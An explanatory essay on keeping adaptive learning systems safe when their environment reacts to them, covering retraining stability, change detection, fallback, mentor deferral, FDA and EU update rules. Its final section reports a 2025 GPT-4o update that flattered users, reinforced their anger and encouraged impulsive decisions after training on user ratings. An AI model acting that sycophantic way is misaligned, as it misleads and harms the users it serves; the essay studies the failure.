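A *stable* policy is the best response to the environment it produces, while the *best* policy performs best after the environment has reacted to it. When the rival matches every price, the shop earns p(100 − 5p), which is highest at a price of $10. The shop therefore started with the best policy, and retraining led it to a stable one that earns $444.

Perdomo and colleagues show that the two points are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change when the data move by one unit. For prices up to $10, this limit is $5 and the actual distance is $3.33. The two points are close only if the environment reacts weakly.

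*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) gives an example in which retraining makes a policy worse. An agent chooses between actions *a* and *b*, and each use of *a* makes *b* more rewarding and *a* less so. With one choice of numbers, always taking *b* yields 0.5 per step, while taking *a* in a quarter of the steps yields an average of 0.525. But under that better policy, *b* yields 0.55 and *a* only 0.45, so retraining drops *a* and the average returns to 0.5.

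### When the transitions react too

Mandal and colleagues extend the theory to MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities both depend on the deployed policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning is badly suited to this, because a tiny change in rewards can move the optimal policy from one extreme to the other. They therefore add a penalty, known as regularisation, and maximise

total reward − (λ/2) × (sum of d(s, a)² over all states and actions),

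where d(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The penalty makes it costly to concentrate on a few actions. Suppose the robot makes one choice between two aisles, and the workers' reaction turns a 0.1-point advantage for the main aisle into a 0.1-point disadvantage. Without a penalty, the robot's use of that aisle drops from 100% to 0%. With λ = 1, it drops only from 55% to 45%, so the workers have less to react to.

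This smoothness is a problem for a pessimistic policy, because spreading visits more evenly means using routes that the policy was trained to avoid. The theorem also requires a very large penalty. For a grid with 25 states, a discount factor of 0.95, fixed transitions and a reward sensitivity of only 0.01, λ must exceed 4.8 million, while the total discounted reward can't exceed 20 if each step earns at most 1. With a penalty that large, retraining would converge to a policy that almost ignores the reward.

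Much weaker penalties worked in the experiments, where one agent steered a character through a grid and others could override its moves. With λ = 1, retraining settled unless the other agents reacted very sharply. Even when they reacted more smoothly, retraining failed to settle if λ was too small.

Randomising is another way to reach stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that common retraining methods reach it under much weaker assumptions if the learner deploys a random mixture of the models produced during retraining. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) finds that this result holds only partly in MDPs. Without any assumption about how the environment reacts, a mixture can reach *local* stability, in which no small change to the policy would improve its performance. It may not reach *global*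 stability, in which no other policy would do better in the same environments.

A simplified version of Mandal's example shows the difference. A robot has to pass through two doors in a row. In half the episodes both left doors are safe, and in the other half both right doors are. If the robot tosses a coin at each door, it survives 25% of the time. If it always goes left at one door and tosses a coin at the other, it still survives 25% of the time. If it always goes left at both, it survives 50% of the time.

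Mandal does prove approximate global stability when the transitions always stay within a distance ε_P of some fixed reference. The proof allows a remaining gap of up to γε_P/(1 − γ)³, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, that is 9 out of a maximum return of 10. Mandal also proves that some gap is unavoidable with limited data, but the proven minimum for these values is only about 0.01, so the true gap could be anywhere between the two.

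None of these stability results limits the harm done before retraining settles. A mixture also keeps running early policies that may have been bad. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for the best policy instead of a stable one, but its result also covers only the policy reached at the end.

### Slow reactions

A slow reaction can make a bad update look good. Suppose the rival keeps its price at $10 for the first week after the shop cuts its own to $7.50, then closes half the remaining price gap each week. The shop's daily revenue is $562 in the first week, $516 in the second, $492 in the third and $480 in the fourth. The shop would approve the cut if it reviewed the results after two weeks.

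*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting each round's environment depend on both the previous environment and the deployed policy. It compares three schedules for the learner: retraining every round, waiting several rounds and using only the latest data, or waiting and combining data from all those rounds, with more weight on recent rounds.

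In the grid experiments, the combined method retrained only every third round but settled fastest, whether the environment changed quickly or slowly. Old data were still useful because the environment had not changed much. But waiting to retrain leaves a harmful policy in place for longer, and the experiments measured how quickly the policy settled, not the harm done in the meantime.

### Forecasting damage that the agent causes

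The environment can also react physically. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that earns 8 points a day by walking or 10 by running, but running wears out its motors and lowers later rewards for both. Suppose each day of running lowers later rewards by 1%. Running still earns 25% more than walking on any given day, so a method that treats the decline as externally caused always chooses running. From the 48th day on, a robot that always runs has earned less in total than one that always walks.

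Their method, OPEN, forecasts how a candidate would perform if it caused the wear itself:

1. Estimate what the candidate would have earned in each past episode, as SPIN does.
2. Look at how this estimate changes from one episode to the next, giving more weight to episodes in which the old policy happened to act as the candidate would.
3. Fit a rule that predicts the next episode's performance from the present one, using earlier episodes to reduce the noise.
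4. Apply the rule repeatedly to forecast performance after deployment.

The weighting in step 2 is the new idea. If the old policy mostly walked, the logs show slow wear, and extending that trend would overestimate how well a policy that runs would perform. In one test of this kind, OPEN correctly predicted that performance would fall faster once the running policy took over. Its forecasts were often more accurate than those of older methods in simulations of worn motors, diabetes patients who change over time, and overused air ambulances.

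The second round of weighting makes the estimates noisier. In the earlier example with ten junctions, a single trip could have a weight of 1,024, so two consecutive trips could have a combined weight of about a million. OPEN also assumes that the rule linking actions to later performance stays fixed, which is plausible for a motor but less so for a rival that changes its strategy. Chandak and colleagues prove that the fitted rule becomes accurate with unlimited data if the relationships are linear, but they don't give a safety bound for finite data.

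### Do small steps and a fixed baseline help?

If the shop moves its price only a tenth of the way to the predicted best at each update, the first cut is to $9.75. The test predicts a gain of about $12 a day, but the shop loses 31 cents. The mistake is much smaller, but ordinary variation in sales would hide it. After ten such updates, the price is $8.20 and still falling toward $6.67, and the shop is losing $16 a day.

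Small steps can change the outcome, not just delay it, when the environment's reaction makes retraining overshoot the stable point. Suppose the policy is one unit from that point and retraining would put it 1.2 units past it on the other side. Moving only halfway leaves the policy 0.1 units away. But if the reaction pushes the policy further in the same direction, from 1 to 1.2, a half step takes it to 1.1. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem for small gradient steps requires the environment to be less sensitive to the policy than their theorem for full retraining does, so it doesn't show that smaller steps widen the range of safe cases.

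A fixed baseline policy is of limited help because its value depends on what the shop deployed before. Once both prices have settled at $6.67, a one-day trial of the old $10 price brings in only $333, compared with $444 for the current price. A test against the baseline therefore makes the updates look like an improvement. If the rival also matches price increases, returning to $10 for good would restore the original $500. If it doesn't, neither the old price nor any other can restore it.

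Comparing revenue with the recorded figure of $500 reveals the decline. With an allowed loss of 10%, the floor is $450, and the shop is below it. But the comparison doesn't identify the cause, since a drop in demand caused by outside factors would look the same.

### Safety during the transition

Two recent methods do limit risk at every update, provided the designer can bound the reaction in advance. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, consider a bank that approves some loan applications automatically and sends the rest to a human. It starts by approving none automatically, which carries no risk of a wrong automatic approval, and then lowers its caution threshold in stages. A new threshold must satisfy

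estimated loss on the latest data + margin of error + τ × (reduction in the threshold) ≤ α.

The τ term accounts for how applicants will react, and τ must be at least as large as their true sensitivity. Suppose the threshold is 0.80, the tolerance α is 0.30, the margin of error is 0.04 and τ = 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.70, where the estimated loss is 0.12, passes because 0.12 + 0.04 + 1 × 0.10 = 0.26, which is below 0.30. Lowering it to 0.65, where the estimated loss is 0.13, fails because 0.13 + 0.04 + 1 × 0.15 = 0.32.

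The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold the bank deploys keeps the true risk within α. In a simulation with real credit records and invented reactions, the risk stayed within its limit when τ was large enough. But the limit was loose enough that the bank could automatically approve applicants who would later default in up to 30% of all applications. Such applicants made up half the data, so up to 60% of them could be approved.

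*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to vehicles. The vehicle keeps clear of a zone around each pedestrian's predicted path. After running a policy many times, the planner measures how far pedestrians strayed from those paths. It then adds an allowance for how much the next policy could change their behaviour.

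In their test with simulated quadcopters, the first radius was 8 metres, and the other aircraft stayed within 1.31 metres of their predicted paths in about nine runs out of ten. Simple recalibration would have cut the radius straight to 1.31 metres. The researchers assumed that each metre of reduction could make the others stray up to 0.6 metres further, so the new radius had to be at least

1.31 + 0.6 × (8 − 3.82) = 3.82 metres.

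By the fifth update, the radius was about 1 metre. In a separate simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the pedestrian at first left the predicted zone in nearly every run with simple recalibration. The method with the allowance met its 90% target throughout. In the quadcopter test, however, all the methods avoided collisions, probably because the other aircraft had also learned to avoid them.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) also adds an allowance before each policy change. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) instead looks for a margin that is safe once the other agents' behaviour has stopped shifting, so it doesn't guarantee safety in the earlier rounds.

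The guarantee from Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues needs a safe starting policy and, in their experiments, permitted an unsafe outcome in up to 10% of runs. Each update carried a 5% risk that the calibration data were misleading, and these risks add up over repeated updates, as they do in high-confidence policy improvement. Neither the researchers' allowance nor τ covers changes with an outside cause, such as a recession or an icy road. The bound on the reaction is much easier to get in a simulation, where the researchers write the pedestrian's behaviour, than on a real street. Logs from a single unchanged policy can't provide this bound because they contain no reactions to an update.

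## When should a system stop adapting, fall back or be certified again?

An allowance for people's reactions protects them only while those reactions stay within the assumed bound. A certificate's guarantee can also fail when any of its other assumptions stops holding, so the operator needs a way to notice such failures and a plan for what to do then.

### A bet that nothing has changed

Suppose the operator records, once per trip, how much longer the warehouse robot's braking distance was than predicted. Oil on the floor would make these errors larger. But an operator who checks for an unusual error after every trip will eventually find one on a dry floor too, so the test has to remain valid however often it is repeated.

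A *conformal martingale* achieves this by treating the test as a game of chance. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use such games to decide when a prediction algorithm needs retraining. A simple version has three steps:

1. Rank the latest error among all the errors so far. Its p-value is the share of errors at least as large, so the fifth largest of 100 gets about 0.05.
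2. Start with a capital of 1 and multiply it by 1.5 − p after each trip. This is a bet on small p-values.
3. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches a threshold c.

If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so p averages 0.5, the multiplier averages 1, and the capital is not expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches c is then at most 1/c, however long the test runs. A threshold of 100 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

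In this invented run, the oil spill happens just before trip 4.

| Trip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Multiplier | 0.88 | 1.15 | 0.69 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.48 |
| Capital | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.70 | 1.01 | 1.32 | 1.84 | 2.21 | 3.27 |

If the p-values then stayed at 0.10, the capital would pass 100 on the 16th oily trip. A lower threshold would raise the alarm earlier but cause more false alarms. The next table shows the delay when the capital starts at 1 and every p-value after the change is 0.10 (a large change) or 0.40 (a small one).

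| Threshold | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Delay, large change | Delay, small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | at most 5% | 9 trips | 32 trips |
| 100 | at most 1% | 14 trips | 49 trips |
| 1,000 | at most 0.1% | 21 trips | 73 trips |

The delay also grows the longer the robot runs without incident, because the bettor loses money while nothing happens. With this bet, the capital typically shrinks by about 4% per trip. After 100 quiet trips it is down to about 0.01, and detecting a large change takes 28 trips instead of 14. After 1,000 quiet trips, detecting the same change takes about 150.

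A standard remedy, CUSUM, compares the current capital with its lowest value so far. With a threshold of 10,000, it detects the large change within 28 trips, however long the quiet period was. Its guarantee is weaker because false alarms will eventually happen, but the average wait for one is at least 10,000 trips, or 200 days at 50 trips a day. In the simulations in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017), conformal martingales were not much slower than the best possible detectors, which require the exact distribution of the data before and after the change.

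A braking error is only an early warning. The operator can also test the certified collision rate of 1% directly by betting against it, multiplying the capital by 4 after each collision and by 0.97 after each trip without one. If the true rate has risen to 4%, the capital takes roughly 200 trips to reach 100, and the robot has about eight collisions in that time.

A policy update can also trigger either test. The operator can reduce this problem by pausing updates during the test, or by choosing a measurement that depends little on the policy, such as the deceleration that a given braking force produces.

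### Changes that matter and changes that don't

Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then gave them red ones. With a threshold of 100, a test based on a neural network's signed prediction errors raised the alarm after a median of 55 red wines. When the test ignored the errors' signs, the median rose to 88. A test based only on how far each wine's measurements were from the training data needed 29 wines, but it would also have raised an alarm if the wines had been unusual but the predictions still accurate.

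Some tests also stopped gaining capital after a while, because the red wines had become part of the data used for ranking and no longer looked unusual. An operator who ignores slow growth in capital may therefore never get an alarm.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, try to separate harmful changes from harmless ones by running two tests side by side. One watches only the inputs. The other watches the prediction errors, and once the inputs have shifted, it reweights the old data to resemble the new inputs. Their example is a model that predicts the risk of sepsis from patients' records:

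| What changes | Test on inputs | Test on errors | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More young adults, a group the model knows well | Alarm | No alarm | Harmless, adapt |
| Much older patients than in the training data | Alarm | Alarm | Inputs too unfamiliar |
| A new microbe that is severe in children | No alarm | Alarm | The link between inputs and outcomes has changed |

On three real datasets with artificially introduced harmful changes, the method needed 116 to 190 observations on average to raise an alarm. At the same false-alarm rate of 1%, a method that tracked how often the model's prediction intervals missed the true value took three to nearly five times as long. These experiments monitored prediction models, whose outputs did not affect the next input. Because a robot's actions affect what it sees next, its operator would need to take one measurement per trip or find another way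 to get comparable observations.

### Four responses to an alarm

An alarm is evidence of a change, but it doesn't determine how to respond. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software for such tests and deliberately keeps the response out of the detector. A robot's operator has four main options: keep the current policy, return to the baseline, stop in a safe place, or ask a person.

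Keeping the current policy makes sense if the alarm is false or the change is harmless. It is also the default while people investigate, because every other option requires action. But the operator should usually stop updating the policy during the investigation, because further changes would make the cause of the alarm harder to find.

Returning to the baseline is the natural response to a bad update, but the baseline was certified in the old environment. If that environment has changed, the certification is no longer a reason to trust the baseline. Suppose an update halved the robot's collision rate, and then a new forklift route opened. The baseline was certified without that route, so its certification doesn't show that returning to it would be safe.

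| Collisions per trip | Old forklift route | New forklift route |
|---|---|---|
| Certified baseline | 1% | 4% |
| Updated policy | 0.5% | 2% |

The operator sees the collision rate rise from 0.5% to 2%. An automatic rollback would double the rate to 4%, because rolling back undoes the policy shift, which in this case was protecting the robot, and leaves the environment shift in place.

The operator could alternate between the two policies to find out which is better now, but a standard test needs about 1,100 trips with each to have an 80% chance of telling a 2% rate from a 4% rate. The timing of a jump in the rate gives faster but weaker evidence. A jump right after an update suggests that the update caused it, while a jump between updates suggests that the environment changed.

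The robot could instead enter a *minimal-risk state*, such as standing still at the side of an aisle. This avoids relying on either policy, but it works only where stopping is safe, and stopping an insulin pump may not be. Reaching the safe state can also be dangerous. On an oily floor, for example, the robot has to start braking while it still has enough room to stop.

### Asking a mentor

Asking a person can help in a situation nobody planned for, provided the system can detect when it should ask. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe.

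The agent assigns a probability to every world-model it considers possible. It selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. Suppose three models have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The shortcut is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in these models, and the main aisle is worth 0.5 in each. With β = 0.8, the agent selects only the first two models and takes the shortcut. With β = 0.95, it also includes the third and takes the main aisle.

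To decide whether to defer, the agent draws a world-model and a guess about the mentor's policy at random from its beliefs. It defers if the mentor's value in that world exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. If the mentor's value is 0.9, the agent's is 0.5 and the random amount is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 20%. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero.

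This lets a pessimistic agent learn about the shortcut without choosing to enter it, because the mentor may go there first. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero.

They also prove that, with a suitable set of models and a high enough β, the agent will probably go its whole lifetime without causing an event that has never happened before. The designers don't have to know how to describe the event. For example, if nobody has ever knocked over a rack, the agent will probably not be the first to do so. But if the mentor has knocked one over, the theorem no longer applies to that event.

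The proofs assume only one thing about the mentor, that its real policy is among those the agent considers possible. The true environment must also be among the agent's world-models. These models can depend on the whole history, so the theory allows for a floor that becomes oily on day 100, as long as the agent gave that possibility some weight from the start. Because the theory is so general, nobody can compute the agent's decisions in realistic cases.

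*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) studies ordinary MDPs in which some mistakes are permanent, such as wedging a robot in a doorway. Most learning algorithms with guarantees try every kind of behaviour, which is unacceptable when mistakes can be permanent. The paper's agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar states and applies the answers to similar ones. The paper proves that both the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than the number of time steps. If the questions grew as the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would ask 100 questions in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million.

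Asking for help requires a mentor whose advice is good and carries over to similar states. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) compares this approach with methods that use no outside help, which need other strong assumptions, such as a policy known in advance to be safe, periodic resets and observable safety costs.

A change in the environment can make both the agent and its mentor less reliable. An agent that has nearly stopped asking its mentor for help may not start again if an oily floor looks the same as a dry one, so an alarm from a change detector should prompt it to ask. A mentor who doesn't know about the oil may also give advice that suits a dry floor. A robot moving at 4 m/s reaches a rack two metres away in half a second, so it has to slow down before it can wait for an answer.

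### Can the system adapt in time?

Some changes come too fast for any amount of learning to help. If the forklift route changes every four days, the robot can't finish its six-day collision test before the next change. It would need to make 75 trips a day but can make only 50, so no policy is ever certified.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) uses a similar ratio, ρ, in a system called LILAC+. The system forecasts how driving conditions will change, and ρ is the speed of adaptation this change requires divided by the speed the system can achieve. It estimates the achievable speed from the largest recent change it handled without an emergency fallback. If ρ exceeds 1, the system tightens its safety limits before the change arrives.

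One of these limits rations the remaining cost budget B over the N steps left:

cost allowed now = (B/N) / (1 + αR + β · max(0, ρ − 1)),

where R is the predicted risk, and α and β are weights. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the robot could normally spend 0.10 per step. If αR = 0.5, β = 1 and ρ = 1.5, the limit falls to 0.05. Two other mechanisms adjust requirements such as the minimum gap between vehicles.

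Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on a simulated car merging onto a motorway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise changed. The reported averages cover 30 runs.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations. LILAC+ removed about two thirds of the rest but earned 8% less reward. However, its detector read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, while a real car would have to infer them. The guarantees hold only if the detection and forecasts are accurate enough and some safe action is always available.

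A companion paper, Tomashevskiy's *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), instead infers the conditions from recent experience. A neural network summarises them as a list of numbers, and a second network forecasts that list ten updates ahead. The required adaptation is the distance between the current and forecast lists. The method bases the achievable adaptation on the sizes of past changes after which violations returned to an acceptable level in time. When the required adaptation exceeds the achievable adaptation, the system can penalise risky actions during learning, block them with a shield, or do both.

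The table shows the share of steps with a violation in the same motorway task, averaged over ten random seeds. "Early" means the first 1,000 steps after a change in traffic, "late" means steps 3,000 to 5,000, and "peak" means the worst stretch of 1,000 steps.

| Method | Early | Peak | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 6.9% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Penalty only | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
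| Both | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

The combination had the lowest early rate, but its margin of error overlaps with that of the shield alone, which did better on the other two measures. The early rate covers the 1,000 steps after a change in traffic, but the traffic had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so that period included about 500 other changes. The experiment therefore shows that the safeguards reduced violations in rapidly changing traffic, but not that they helped after a single change. The paper also gives no full results for driving performance, so some of the shield's safety may have come from excessive caution.

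Tomashevskiy's *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the forecasting idea to other simulated road layouts and reports far fewer collisions. It assumes that the sequence of conditions follows a learnable pattern, which is true of rush hour but usually not of an oil spill.

### Approving updates in advance

If every update needs a new approval, a manufacturer may leave an outdated system in use simply to avoid the wait. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers makers of medical devices a way round this. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the agency approve certain future updates together with the original device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance issued that August, recommends that a plan have three parts:

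- The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

*Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, 2025) explains what goes into each part of a plan. Typical changes are retraining on new data to improve performance, accepting new inputs or compatible hardware, and some changes in how people use the device. The description of changes should state whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every device will get the same one. The protocol covers data collection, retraining, performance tests with criteria fixed in advance, and how updates reach users. The impact assessment must cover the effect of each change separately and of all the changes combined.

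For example, a plan for a glucose forecaster like the one that guided insulin doses in the diabetes experiments might allow retraining on new patients' data if the average error in every age group stays below 10 mg/dL. An update with an error of 9 in every group could go ahead without another review. An update with an error of 12 for children would fall outside the plan, even though the plan lists retraining. An update that meets the target but recommends doses of a different drug would also fall outside it.

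In a webinar on the previous version of the guidance, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials said that the manufacturer must assess a change outside the plan under the ordinary rules, which in most cases means a new submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too. Plans are optional, and each is tied to the device version that the agency approved with it.

The guidance is not binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, but a federal statute provides the exemption for updates that follow an approved plan. Few manufacturers used it at first. Carvalho counted 1,016 devices with AI that the FDA had approved by the end of 2024, and only 15 had a plan.

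A plan of this kind certifies a procedure for producing policies, whereas the certificates described so far mostly cover a single policy. That suits a learning system, but it makes the choice of test data crucial. Carvalho describes a process that tests each updated model on a mixture of old and new data. Suppose the model is right in 95% of 1,000 old cases and in 60% of 100 new ones. Its overall accuracy is 92%, so it would pass a 90% criterion even though it is wrong for 40% of current patients. Separate criteria for old and new data would reveal the problem.

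### The European rule

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Recital 128* lists changes to the software architecture or intended purpose as examples. For systems that keep learning after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The binding version is in Article 43(4). Its original wording, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, also requires the provider to describe these changes in the technical documentation.

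These obligations don't apply yet. Amendments passed in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. One reason was that technical standards were missing. The first appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

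The European rule is also less specific than the American guidance. Carvalho criticises the Act for not clearly defining which changes are substantial and for giving little detail on how a provider should plan and test them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that companies other than the original provider may modify a system or move it into a high-risk use, and must also anticipate when doing so triggers new obligations.

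Both rules apply to changes in the product. If a hospital begins using unchanged software on much older patients, neither rule requires a new approval, although the old test results may no longer apply. Monitoring after release, which the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, has to detect this kind of change.

### An update that passed its tests

A system can meet its release criteria and still be unfit for use. For example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to roll it back three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

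OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

Part of the cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The trial with users was a poor safeguard against this fault because people tend to like flattery, so a model trained to win their approval could do well in a trial that measured it.

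The rollback took about a day and restored the earlier behaviour. It worked because the update had caused the problem and ChatGPT's users had changed little since the week before, so the previous version was still a sound baseline.
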